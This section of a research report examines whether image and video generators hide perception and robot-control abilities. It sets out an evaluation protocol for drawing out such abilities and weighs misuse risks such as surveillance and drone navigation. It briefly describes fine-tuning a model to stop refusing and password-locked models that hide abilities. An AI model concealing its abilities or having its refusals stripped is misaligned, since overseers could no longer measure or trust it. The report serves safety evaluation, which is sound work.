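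In one case, the developers deliberately included the task in training. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested image generators with prompts alone and no further training. The open-weight Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 had a depth error of 0.056 on NYUv2, after the usual scaling and shifting, compared with 0.060 for Marigold's current version. But Di and colleagues note that Qwen's technical report lists depth estimation among the examples used for instruction tuning, so they treat the score as close to that of a model trained for the task.

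Other researchers have missed that Qwen-Image-Edit had depth supervision. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tested three open editors, including Qwen's, and describes all of them as having had none. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) makes the same claim about Qwen-Image-Edit. The first paper also found that another editor, LongCat-Image-Edit, beat Qwen's on NYUv2. That result would be more informative if LongCat's developers could confirm that they never trained it on depth maps.

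Qwen's disclosed training on depth estimation may also partly explain why Marigold V2 estimated depth more accurately when built on Qwen-Image-Edit than on FLUX.2 klein or Stable Diffusion. In Di and colleagues' tests, FLUX.2-dev, a larger relative of klein, couldn't produce a usable depth map from a prompt. But klein became a good depth estimator after fine-tuning, so failure at prompting is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve.

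To check for contamination, Di and colleagues asked the generators to pick out objects in manga and paintings, where training masks are presumably scarce. On manga, Google's closed Nano Banana Pro scored an average overlap of 55.9 out of 100, compared with 18.0 for the best specialised system. The open models did badly, with 13.0 for Qwen-Image-Edit and 9.2 for FLUX.2-dev. Nano Banana Pro's score makes simple memorisation unlikely. But a model could learn segmentation from masks of ordinary photographs and apply it to drawings, so the test can't rule out training on masks.

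### How much did light tuning add to Vision Banana?

The main argument for crediting Vision Banana's understanding to its parent model is that the tuning was light. Gabeur and colleagues mixed in vision tasks at "a very low ratio", but they don't disclose the ratio or the number of examples. A small share of a very large training run can still be a lot of data. For instance, one per cent of 100 million examples is a million.

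Vision Banana's picture quality did not drop after tuning, but the tuning could still have taught it a lot. FLUX 3, for example, kept its video quality after learning to predict robot movements, which was certainly a new skill.

Di and colleagues have since supplied the missing test of Nano Banana Pro before the tuning. It scored 67.1 on RefCOCOg at marking objects from a description, not far below Vision Banana's 73.8. Its depth error on NYUv2 was 0.123 even after scaling and shifting, whereas Vision Banana's was 0.081 for depths in metres, without either adjustment. None of the generators Di and colleagues tested could reliably produce surface directions from a prompt, although Vision Banana beat specialised systems at this on indoor scenes. The tests used different prompts and samples, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but Gabeur and colleagues' inference looks well supported for segmentation,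 weaker for depth, and unproven for surface directions.

Tuning helps partly by teaching the model what format the output should take. Di and colleagues raised Qwen-Image-Edit's average overlap from 11.6 to 36.3 without changing the model, by telling it to make the target white and everything else black instead of just asking it to segment the target.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, tried to reproduce the result with open weights and public data. They trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen-Image-2.1 on about 1.1 million examples, but the adapted model scored below Vision Banana on every benchmark. On NYUv2, its best version estimated depth roughly correctly for 49.7 per cent of pixels, compared with Vision Banana's 94.8. Most of the error was in the overall scale, since multiplying each depth map by the single number that corrected its median raised the score to 92.6 per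 cent.

The scale of the model's distances changed with the random noise, even for the same photograph. Combining ten attempts from an earlier version raised the score from 34.8 to 51.6 per cent. The layout of the scene, however, was nearly right throughout the main training runs. Lin and colleagues describe this as geometry that the model learns early, but both runs started from a version that had already trained on depth, and Qwen's models may have been trained on it before that. The experiment therefore shows the difference between layout and scale more clearly than it shows whether the ability came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

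It does show that lightly tuning a good generator isn't always enough to produce a model like Vision Banana. Google may have had a better generator, better examples or more of them, but outsiders can't tell which.

### Could another component supply the ability?

In GenCeption, the text encoder receives only an instruction, such as a request for depth, and not the video, so it can't determine how far away anything is. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), however, the prompt encoder in Qwen's image models is a multimodal language model, which can take in pictures as well as text.

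In Open Vision Banana, this encoder has 8 billion parameters and the generator has 7 billion. The encoder may identify which object "the man on the left" refers to before the generator draws anything. One could measure the encoder's contribution by withholding the photograph from it but not from the generator.

Some closed systems also get help from another model. Vision Banana's score on ReasonSeg, which poses indirect questions about a picture, depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each question into a plain description. Veo's prompt rewriter may similarly contribute to its results on puzzles. Captions are a less direct source of help for Qwen's generator, as they are for Wan. A vision-language model described the spatial relations between objects in the Qwen generator's training images.

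### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A clean test would have to train several networks from scratch with the same architecture, videos and amount of computing. *LeVJEPA* (2026) comes close to this design but doesn't include a generator. It compares a video-trained network with a DINOv2 trained on single frames from the same footage, using equal total computing. The video network nearly equalled DINOv2 at recognising objects and was far better at recognising actions.

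For depth, researchers would need four networks:

- one with no pretraining
- one that learned without generating, such as a V-JEPA, from footage with every depth map, mask and green screen removed
- a generator trained on the same cleaned footage
- a generator trained on the original footage

They would fine-tune all four on $n$ labelled examples and measure the error $E(n)$ on unfamiliar kinds of scene. The total benefit of the last network's pretraining then splits into three parts:

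$$E_{\text{none}}-E_{\text{original}}=\underbrace{(E_{\text{none}}-E_{\text{other}})}_{\text{any pretraining}}+\underbrace{(E_{\text{other}}-E_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{learning to generate}}+\underbrace{(E_{\text{clean}}-E_{\text{original}})}_{\text{task images in the data}} .$$

If the errors were, hypothetically, 0.50, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, any pretraining would reduce the error by 0.35, learning to generate by a further 0.03, and stray depth maps by another 0.02. Repeating the test with different values of $n$ would show what fine-tuning adds. If fine-tuning teaches only a format, the error should drop within the first few hundred examples and then level off. Researchers could check this by first training each network to draw something trivial in shades of grey, such as the photograph's brightness, so that it learned the format before training on any depth maps.

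Testing this on small generators is affordable, since Englert and Dubbelman's runs took between 144 and 224 hours of GPU time each. But some abilities may appear only in much larger generators, and training Wan several times would cost far more than most laboratories can spend. Developers could start more cheaply by searching their existing training data and publishing how many depth maps and masks they find.

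### How confident to be about each ability

The evidence that the ability comes from pretraining is strongest for matching points between pictures, because DIFT used no further training and worked with a generator trained only on unlabelled photographs. Recognising objects also required no fine-tuning, but Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so some of its knowledge of object names came from outside the generator.

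Pretraining very likely also teaches generators to represent which things are nearer and how a scene is laid out, since simple probes found this in an unmodified Stable Diffusion. It is much less certain that a network has to learn to generate in order to learn this. Whether pretraining teaches distances in metres is also less clear, since the only strong results come from Vision Banana, whose tuning data are undisclosed.

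How much of the ability to segment comes from pretraining depends on the model. Nano Banana Pro had most of this ability before tuning. When prompted, the open-weight FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit scored only about 31 and 32 on RefCOCOg, less than half of Nano Banana Pro's 72. An open model that segments well therefore probably gets more of its ability from fine-tuning.

Frozen video generators contain information about speed and gravity, so fine-tuning can't have put it there, although some of what the probes detected came from the input clips. Much of Wan's measured skill at puzzles came from practice clips. No one can determine how much of Veo's skill came from each source without access to its data and its prompt rewriter. Robot control is the clearest case of an ability that came from the later training, because the movements themselves came from robot recordings.

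## How should evaluators look for abilities a model was not built to show?

To judge the risks of a release, an evaluator needs to know how much users could get out of the model and how much effort and money that would take. Tests of ordinary use don't measure this. The evaluator doesn't have to settle where an ability came from. If a week of fine-tuning turns a generator into a good depth estimator, users can do the same, whether the knowledge came from the fine-tuning or was already in the model.

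### Why ordinary use gives only a lower bound

Let $e$ be one way of getting a model to do a task, such as a prompt, a probe or a course of fine-tuning, and let $s(e)$ be the resulting score. The most that a user with budget $B$ can reach is

$$S(B)=\max_{e\,:\,\text{cost}(e)\le B}\,s(e).$$

An evaluator who tries a single prompt $e_0$ within budget $B$ learns only that $S(B)\ge s(e_0)$. A good score proves that the ability can be elicited within that budget, but a bad score is only weak evidence that it can't. The starting picture can matter as much as the wording. As Wiedemer and colleagues point out, the same maze could be presented as a black-and-white grid, a video game or an apartment seen from above.

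A test score is a lower bound on ability only if the model's successes are genuine. Lucky guesses and test answers in the training data can both raise a score. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to collect specific evidence of memorisation before throwing out a high score.

Open weights remove the limits that a developer can set on a hosted model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off an open model's built-in filters, and can fine-tune the model to add abilities. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods for language models, people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release. An evaluator of an open model therefore has to estimate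 $S(B)$ for the people who might download it.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI made such an estimate before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which covered biology and cybersecurity. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to make it as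 capable as possible in each field.

The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' baseline, so testing only the released version would have been badly misleading. But the fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. Fine-tuning changed little in cybersecurity. The released model hadn't refused those tasks, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to use software tools.

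Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so someone else might get further, and the result isn't a true upper bound. It works better as a practical ceiling for people with less skill or money than OpenAI's team. They also compared gpt-oss with three other open models that they hadn't fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

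How much do improvements after training usually add? Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for language models and expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain,

$$\text{gain}=\frac{C'}{C},$$

where $C$ is the computing used to train the model and $C'$ is what it would take to train an unimproved model to the same score. Most techniques had a gain above 5 and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, not counting human labour. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate, but the general pattern is clear enough.

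The measure stops working when an improvement gives a model a new kind of output. No amount of extra video pretraining would make Wan produce motor commands, so for robot control there is no $C'$ to calculate. This is a reason to expect a wider gap between ordinary use and fine-tuned ability in generators than in gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools. Many generators have had no comparable training in perception, and Wiedemer and colleagues liken Veo 3 to a language model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Prompting alone therefore probably misses more of a generator's potential ability than a chatbot's.

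### What a dozen attempts can show

Evaluators also underestimate a model when they try too few times. The survey of Veo 3 used twelve videos per task. Suppose a model fails all twelve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{12}$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still 5 per cent is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/12}\approx 0.22 .$$

At 95 per cent confidence, twelve failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 22 per cent. An evaluator would need 59 to rule out rates above 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out rates above 1 per cent. One success in twelve attempts is consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 38 per cent.

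These gaps matter because some safety policies set their thresholds at low success rates. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 policy under which Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time. A model with exactly that success rate would fail every attempt in 28 per cent of twelve-attempt tests. Trying 59 different pictures is also more informative than trying one picture 59 times.

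The opposite mistake is to read a high score over many attempts as reliability. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts. If all the mazes were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.78,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.22^{1/10}\approx 0.14 .$$

That is about one success in seven attempts. With 50 mazes in the test, the rate could vary from roughly 10 to 20 per cent through sampling error alone.

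A pass@10 of 78 per cent is compatible with an average success rate per attempt of anywhere from 14 per cent, if all the mazes were equally hard, to 78 per cent, if the model always solved 78 per cent of them and never solved the rest. The mazes probably varied in difficulty, so the average was probably above 14 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report the single-attempt rate alongside pass@10.

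Whether the lower figure is good enough depends on the use. Someone with a program that checks mazes can generate seven videos and keep the one that works, but someone using a generator to steer a robot can't undo the six bad attempts. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about hacking exercises, estimating that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the hardest set. A well-funded group might manage that when searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

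### A protocol for a video generator

The published guidance was written mainly for language models, but most of it also applies to image and video generators. In the protocol below, evaluators start with tests that require few resources and use the results to decide where more resource-intensive tests are worth running.

Evaluators should choose which abilities to test by starting with outcomes serious enough to affect a release and working back to what a model would have to do to contribute to them. They should also write down in advance what score would cause concern. An ability with no plausible route to harm can wait, even if it is impressive. For each remaining ability, evaluators need separate sets of examples for developing the test and for computing the final score. Several of the probing studies described earlier used the test answers to choose the best layer or noise level, which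 is acceptable for a scientific comparison but inflates an absolute score.

Evaluators should next prompt the model with many wordings, starting images and random seeds. METR's guidelines class some of the resulting failures as spurious, meaning that a small fix would remove them without changing the underlying ability. If a video generator solves a puzzle but then lets the camera drift, for example, the evaluator should correct the problem or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as Veo 3's tendency to rotate objects about the wrong axis. Evaluators should try to overcome these on the development examples, but count them as failures in the final score if they persist. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix for one task could harm performance on another. For instance, the best noise level for a probe varies from task to task. METR presents these categories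 as informed guesses that it hasn't tested experimentally.

Evaluators who have the weights can then probe the frozen network. Probes take little compute and can cover many abilities, so they are a good way to choose candidates for fine-tuning. The raw latents and an untrained network can serve as controls. A good result is a reason to investigate further, but evaluators shouldn't stop at a bad one if missing the ability would have serious consequences, because they may not have tried the right layer or a powerful enough probe.

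Evaluators should state a budget for fine-tuning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting negative results. The institute also uses elicitation to model malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For a generator, evaluators could use three levels. The prices here assume, for illustration, that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour.

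| User | Resources | Processor hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | one graphics card for a week | 168 | $336 |
| Small company | eight processors for 30 days | 5,760 | $11,520 |
| Well-funded organisation | a budget like the one in OpenAI's test | 500,000 | $1 million |

The hobbyist budget is realistic, since training Marigold V2 took less than a week on one GPU. Saving checkpoints during training would show how quickly the ability appears. If most of the gain comes in the first day, the larger budgets matter less.

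The next step is to compare the result with what people can already get. The fairest comparison gives older open generators the same fine-tuning, which OpenAI didn't do with its rival models, and includes the best specialised model that anyone can download. The release then adds

$$\Delta(B)=S_{\text{new}}(B)-\max\big\{S_{\text{old}}(B),\,s_{\text{specialist}}\big\},$$

where $S_{\text{old}}$ is the best result from an older generator, $s_{\text{specialist}}$ is the specialist's score, and a higher score means a better result. The answer can differ by task even for one model, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared GenCeption with specialists. A small $\Delta$ isn't always reassuring. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could together reach a dangerous level, so evaluators should report the absolute score too.

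The report should give the computing cost, the staff time, the amount and source of the training data, and the cost of running the converted model. It should also include what didn't work. METR recommends that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that another team later try to do so.

Evaluators can test their search procedure on a model that was deliberately given a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to reveal an ability only when given a password, then measured how well various techniques could bring it out without the password. A generator could be trained the same way, for example to draw correct depth maps only when the prompt contains a particular word. If the evaluators fail to find the ability, their negative results on other models deserve less trust.

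Finally, the threshold needs a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest acting before a model's ability reaches a dangerous level, because later techniques may raise its score. GenCeption's depth error fell by roughly a quarter after one modest addition to its training videos, so a margin smaller than that may be too small.

### Has anyone tested a generator this way?

No one appears to have published a safety test like this for an image or video generator, although developers or government institutes may have run one privately. The perception and robotics studies include many of the parts such a test would need, but they were designed to build better systems or understand the networks, not to measure what a given user could achieve or what a release would add.

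Safety tests of generators have mostly examined the pictures and videos they produce. *VMDT* (2025) tested four open video generators and one closed one with requests for harmful content. The open models had no mechanism for refusing, so they accepted every request. When the requests were set in more complicated scenes, the models often failed to produce the harmful content, which *VMDT* attributes to limited ability rather than better safety. A more capable generator could therefore produce more harmful content on the same test.

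*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) deals with cases where evaluators can't produce the content. Without generating any images, it looks for signs that someone has specialised an open image model for illegal material. Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights, so a similar method might one day help find public copies of a generator that people have adapted for perception or control.

The closest precedent is *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which tested open biological models whose developers had left hazardous material out of the training data. Both probing and fine-tuning suggested that users might still recover some of the missing abilities. Counting refusals would have been pointless because these models aren't chatbots, and it would be pointless for most image and video generators for the same reason.

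### Is the list of possible abilities endless?

Nobody can test every task a video generator might learn. One objection is therefore that a search for unadvertised abilities has no clear stopping point, and that a report listing no such abilities would falsely reassure readers about the tasks that weren't tested.

Starting from consequences makes the list of abilities to look for much shorter, because many different tasks lead to the same few kinds of serious harm. Abilities also come in families. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same method for depth, surface directions, segmentation and camera position, so success at one is a reason to expect success at the others. Evaluators could fine-tune for one or two abilities in each family and probe for the rest.

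This doesn't fully answer the objection. Evaluators can only work back from harms they have thought of, and families can mislead. GenCeption, for example, handled pictures well but struggled to learn joint coordinates alongside them. Evaluators should report what they tested and make no claim about the rest. Open weights let outside researchers look for what the developer missed, which Casper and colleagues count as a benefit, but by then anyone else can use what those researchers find.

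Publishing the results may also teach people how to repeat the work. OpenAI's team described their methods only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private. Evaluators of image and video generators could do the same when they test for harmful uses. Withholding details would achieve little for depth estimation, since detailed recipes are already public.

### Can small developers afford it?

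OpenAI's test assumed a budget that most small developers don't have. In an example protocol for testing whether AI systems can act autonomously, METR (2024) aimed to keep the cost to a few million dollars and the time to about a month, and called this cheap compared with training a leading model. A university group that releases a video generator couldn't afford that.

Tests of perception can cost far less, as the hobbyist budget shows. A developer who has trained a large generator from scratch can also usually afford to fine-tune it, if Davidson and colleagues' figure of 1 per cent holds roughly for generators. Fine-tuning is harder to afford for those who only adapt someone else's model, but they could rely on a full evaluation of the original and test only what they changed. METR suggests developing cheaper tests with a known relationship to the full ones, and keeping the full tests for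 the highest stakes. Probes could serve as the cheaper tests for generators if researchers first measured how well probe scores predict the results of fine-tuning.

Testing a generator for robotics ability remains expensive. DreamZero's conversion took hundreds of hours of robot recordings, and physical tests require robots. Simulated benchmarks would give small developers a first estimate of this ability, and government institutes or larger companies could run physical tests on the generators that do well.

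More attempts also cost more. METR's protocol has evaluators repeat the tests until the 95 per cent confidence interval lies wholly below the threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. They must also correct for stopping early, because checking after every round gives them extra chances to get a good result by luck. A developer who can't afford enough attempts can still reach a decision by assuming that the model has crossed the threshold.

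### When to test again

People can do more with Wan 2.1 now than when it was released, even though its weights haven't changed. An evaluation done the week of the release would have missed the abilities that DreamZero and GenCeption later showed, unless it had included ambitious fine-tuning.

A developer could therefore commit to retesting when any of these happens:

- someone publishes a method that clearly improves on the evaluators' own result, for this model or one with a similar design
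- a large new training set for a relevant ability becomes public, such as the 500,000 puzzle clips that raised Wan 2.2's reasoning score
- the cost of fine-tuning or running the model falls enough to bring it within reach of a new group of users
- a closely related model turns out to have the ability
- a fixed period passes, perhaps six months, without any of the above

Evaluators could also record the score they expect a year later. METR recommends checking such projections against later performance, and repeated underestimates would be a reason to widen the safety margin.

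Retesting can't bring back downloaded weights, and Casper and colleagues note that it is hard even to track where open models spread and how people use them. Evaluators can still use the new results to warn people who need to prepare for the ability. The results can also change the decision about the next model, because the same recipe will often work on it.

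## What could these abilities be misused for, and how much do they add?

An evaluator who finds a strong ability still has to ask what people could do with it. The same depth estimate can keep a warehouse robot from hitting a shelf or guide an armed drone between buildings. Whether releasing a generator makes the drone use more likely depends largely on what drone builders can already download.

### One ability, several uses

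Segmentation separates each person in a video from the background, and pose estimation locates each person's joints. Together, these could help a police force or a stalker follow someone through a crowd. A physiotherapist could use the same outputs to measure a patient's walk from phone footage, and a biologist could use them to study wild animals. GenCeption may suit the biologist, because it handled animals after training mostly on people, and labelled footage of rare species is scarce.

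Navigation relies on depth and camera position. A drone that estimates both from its own camera can keep flying when someone jams its satellite positioning, whether it carries medicine or explosives. A device could use depth estimates to warn blind people about obstacles. A system that predicts actions could load a dishwasher, handle dangerous chemicals in a laboratory, or operate a weapon without human control.

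Robotics has the best evidence of benefit so far. Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 on data from a Google robot not included in its earlier training. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 80.0 per cent of attempts on a simulated benchmark, compared with 52.4 per cent for Google's original controller. The uses in medicine, accessibility and science are plausible but mostly untested. Wang and colleagues, for example, evaluated GenCeption on standard benchmarks, not with patients or blind users.

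*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can run a downloaded model on their own computers without sharing data with its developer. This makes open weights useful for analysing sensitive footage, such as a hospital's videos of patients. It also means the developer wouldn't know if someone used the model to analyse footage of a protest.

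### Has anyone used a content generator this way?

There appears to be no public record of anyone using a converted image or video generator for real surveillance or to aim a weapon. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because someone who runs a model privately leaves few traces. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) also note in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* that makers of surveillance technology often try to hide it.

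However, researchers have used diffusion models for re-identification, a central task in surveillance that involves recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge of Diffusion Model for Person Search* (2025) describes a system that finds a chosen person in photographs of whole scenes. The system must first find everyone in the scene, which depends on what people have in common, and then pick out one of them, which depends on how they differ. Training one network to do both creates a conflict. The researchers avoided this by extracting separate features for each task from a diffusion model, which needed no fine-tuning.

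*SD-ReID* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to match people across aerial and ground-level views. *Unleashing the Potential of Pre-Trained Diffusion Models for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2025) also starts from existing diffusion models. *DiffReID* (2026) instead trains a diffusion process on features that mark an object's identity, so it is weaker evidence of what a released generator has already learned.

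These are research projects, and they don't show that anyone needs a generator for the task. *SD-ReID* cites FastReID, a software toolbox for re-identification published in 2023.

### How the marginal-risk framework works

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues assess it in six steps, which they adapted from computer security. Applied to tracking people, the steps look like this:

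1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A stalker with one graphics card is a different threat from a police force with thousands of cameras.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Both could already use ordinary tracking software.
3. Describe the existing defences. Privacy law may restrain the police force, and the stalker usually can't get the footage.
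4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps by using the same technology.
6. State the assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The fourth step takes more than a benchmark. The quantity $\Delta(B)$ in the evaluation protocol compares scores, while marginal risk compares harm:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with release}} - H_{\text{without release}} .$$

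Both terms should include the defences that people would have in each case. $\Delta H$ stays near zero despite a better score if existing tools are already good enough or if something else limits the attacker. The stalker is limited by access to cameras, which a better segmentation model doesn't provide.

Few studies had done all this when Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven analyses of misuse. Six were incomplete and so didn't establish an increase in risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In two preliminary assessments of their own, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for making sexual images of real people. The first judgement is from February 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding such flaws.

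The "without release" case can also be a closed version of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release would be safe, because a company screening requests to find software flaws can't easily tell an attacker from a defender. The same is true of perception, where a request to outline every pedestrian in a street video could come from a traffic planner or from someone watching a neighbour.

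By its own description, the framework covers known risks and can't account for risks that nobody has thought of. An unadvertised capability therefore enters the analysis only after someone has found it and connected it to a harm.

### What people can already download

For most perception tasks, specialised models are the natural baseline. These are the licences of the main open ones, with Wan for comparison:

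| Model | Main use | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | outlining and tracking objects | 0.8 billion | Meta's own, with limits on use |
| Depth Anything 3, Giant | depth and camera position | 1.15 billion | non-commercial |
| Depth Anything 3, Large | depth and camera position | 0.35 billion | non-commercial |
| Depth Anything 3, Base | depth and camera position | 0.12 billion | Apache 2.0 |
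| Depth Anything 3, Small | depth and camera position | 0.08 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Depth Anything 3, Metric | depth in metres | 0.35 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.1 | making videos | 1.3 or 14 billion | Apache 2.0 |

A generator probably adds little to the ability to follow people through video. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1*, the latest version can track 128 objects at once on a single data-centre chip, about seven times as fast as before. Users must share their contact details to get it, but it was still downloaded 79,176 times in a month. Generators add even less to object recognition, where OpenCLIP beat Stable Diffusion on every collection in the 2023 tests and needed far less computing.

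The generators also add little for depth estimation and navigation. *Depth Anything 3*, by Lin, Chen and colleagues, includes software that processes very long videos in under 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, less than a third of what the large GenCeption model needs for a short clip. Other developers have already connected Depth Anything 3 to ROS 2, a standard software system for robots, to estimate depth in real time. On the Sintel benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that GenCeption located the camera somewhat more accurately than Depth Anything 3's Giant model, with an average error of 0.050 against 0.065. Their rotation errors were nearly equal, at 0.464 for GenCeption and 0.456 for Giant.

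GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that military drones have to work where enemies jam their connections, so their models must be small and fast enough to run on board. A depth model with 80 million parameters is much easier to fit on a drone than a converted generator with 14 billion.

Armed forces and their suppliers also have better training data than anyone could get from a content generator. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine to train AI for drones. A group with data like this has little reason to start from Wan to build a target recognition system.

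The ability to read speed or gravity from a generator's activations adds almost nothing to any of these threats yet. The probes worked on simulated balls, and anyone who can track an object and estimate its distance can calculate its speed.

#### Do the licences change the comparison?

A generator's licence may allow law-abiding users to do things that the specialised models' licences don't. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) lets people use, modify and redistribute SAM 3 for free. But it bars activities covered by US arms-export regulations, and uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes", espionage and weapons. It's unclear whether this rules out all military use or only the kinds that trade controls already forbid. A defence contractor could avoid that question by converting Wan, which is available under the Apache licence.

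The larger Depth Anything 3 models are licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company that respects licences would have to choose a smaller model or build its own from something like Wan. The smaller models have the same Apache licence as Wan, which weakens Wan's licensing advantage.

The difference hardly matters to someone who intends to break the law. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers struggle to enforce such restrictions and that malicious users can easily ignore them. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaches it and require them to delete the model, but only if it learns of the breach.

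### Where a generator could add more

#### Several tasks in one model

Because one GenCeption model handles several tasks, a small team would have only one model to maintain. The team could also skip running a separate program to find the people in each frame. Wang and colleagues point out that many pose estimators need this step, while the GenCeption version trained to locate joints takes the whole frame.

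Combining the tasks in one model is mainly a convenience, because programmers can already run several specialised models on the same video and combine the results. A combined model might matter more if the tasks improved one another, but joint training has so far helped few of GenCeption's tasks.

#### Less need for labelled data

Someone who wants an output that no specialised model provides has to train a model for it, and labelled examples are often the expensive part. GenCeption avoided much of this cost by using mostly synthetic training footage, for which the rendering software supplied the labels.

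This could help a hospital studying a rare condition or a small armed group with far less than 500,000 hours of war footage. The benefit would be greatest for unusual outputs. SAM 3 already accepts short descriptions of a very wide range of objects, so a group that only wants to find vehicles doesn't need to train anything.

We can't yet say how large this advantage is. Wan's low error after training on little depth data is encouraging for good uses and worrying for harmful ones, but specialised models already estimate depth well. A more useful test would fine-tune a generator and a specialised model on the same few hundred examples of a task that specialised models do badly.

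#### Searching video with a sentence

Language-guided search is probably where a generator adds most to surveillance. SAM 3 takes short phrases such as "red car", while GenCeption can follow a longer description that depends on movement, such as a person who puts down a bag and walks away. On Ref-DAVIS, GenCeption scored 76.4 and SAM 3 scored 41.3, or 64.5 when Gemini 3.5 Flash helped with the description. Investigators could use this kind of search to find a missing child in recorded footage, and a government could use it to find people who handed out leaflets.

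However, VoCap came close to GenCeption on that test with only 0.4 billion parameters. If its weights or those of a similar model are available, the advantage nearly disappears for descriptions like those in Ref-DAVIS. It might remain for descriptions of movement, though GenCeption's larger lead on those may be partly due to its training data.

Running costs also limit mass surveillance. The large version of GenCeption processes 8 frames a second on one chip, so it needs three chips to keep up with one camera recording at 24 frames a second. A city with 1,000 cameras would need 3,000 chips. Analysing only one frame a second from each camera would cut this to 125 chips, which a government could easily afford, but GenCeption was trained on video at 24 frames a second and might miss quick movements at the lower rate.

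Clip length is another problem. At full speed, 81 frames last less than three and a half seconds, so the model can't connect someone putting down a bag with the same person leaving a minute later. For now, the method looks more useful for searching a few important recordings than for watching a whole city.

#### Robot control

Video pretraining has been more useful for robot control than for any other ability, but Wan's hidden ability to control robots no longer adds much. Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action, which their developers openly offer as robot controllers, did much better than the Wan-based DreamZero on RoboLab-120. Anyone assessing a new content generator for this ability now has to compare it with those two.

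The advertised controllers should be assessed separately. According to Runway, Praxis-1 can run on a computer inside the robot, so it doesn't need a connection that someone could jam. Runway's partners have used it on a humanoid robot, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot.

Still, the best of these models failed more than half of a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A person planning harm would also need a suitable machine, recordings to adapt the model, and a reason to prefer it to remote control. GovAI writes that drones can't yet carry out missions consistently without human control, despite armed forces' considerable efforts. A released video generator is unlikely to give a small group an ability that well-funded armed forces still lack, though the gap may narrow as the models improve.

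### Sexual images and fraud

The clearest harms from open image generators come from their advertised ability to make pictures. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open models to make vast numbers of sexual images of others without their consent.

Before open generators, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 an automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open generators let users fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared a fine-tuned model, people with no editing skill could use it. A closed generator can block requests for such images, but users can easily get round an open one's safeguards.

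Defences are also weak. Many image generators run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically remove them from circulation. Kapoor and colleagues think websites can do more about specially tailored models and the images themselves. The non-profit Stop NCII, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms, but people can still share them through encrypted or anonymous channels.

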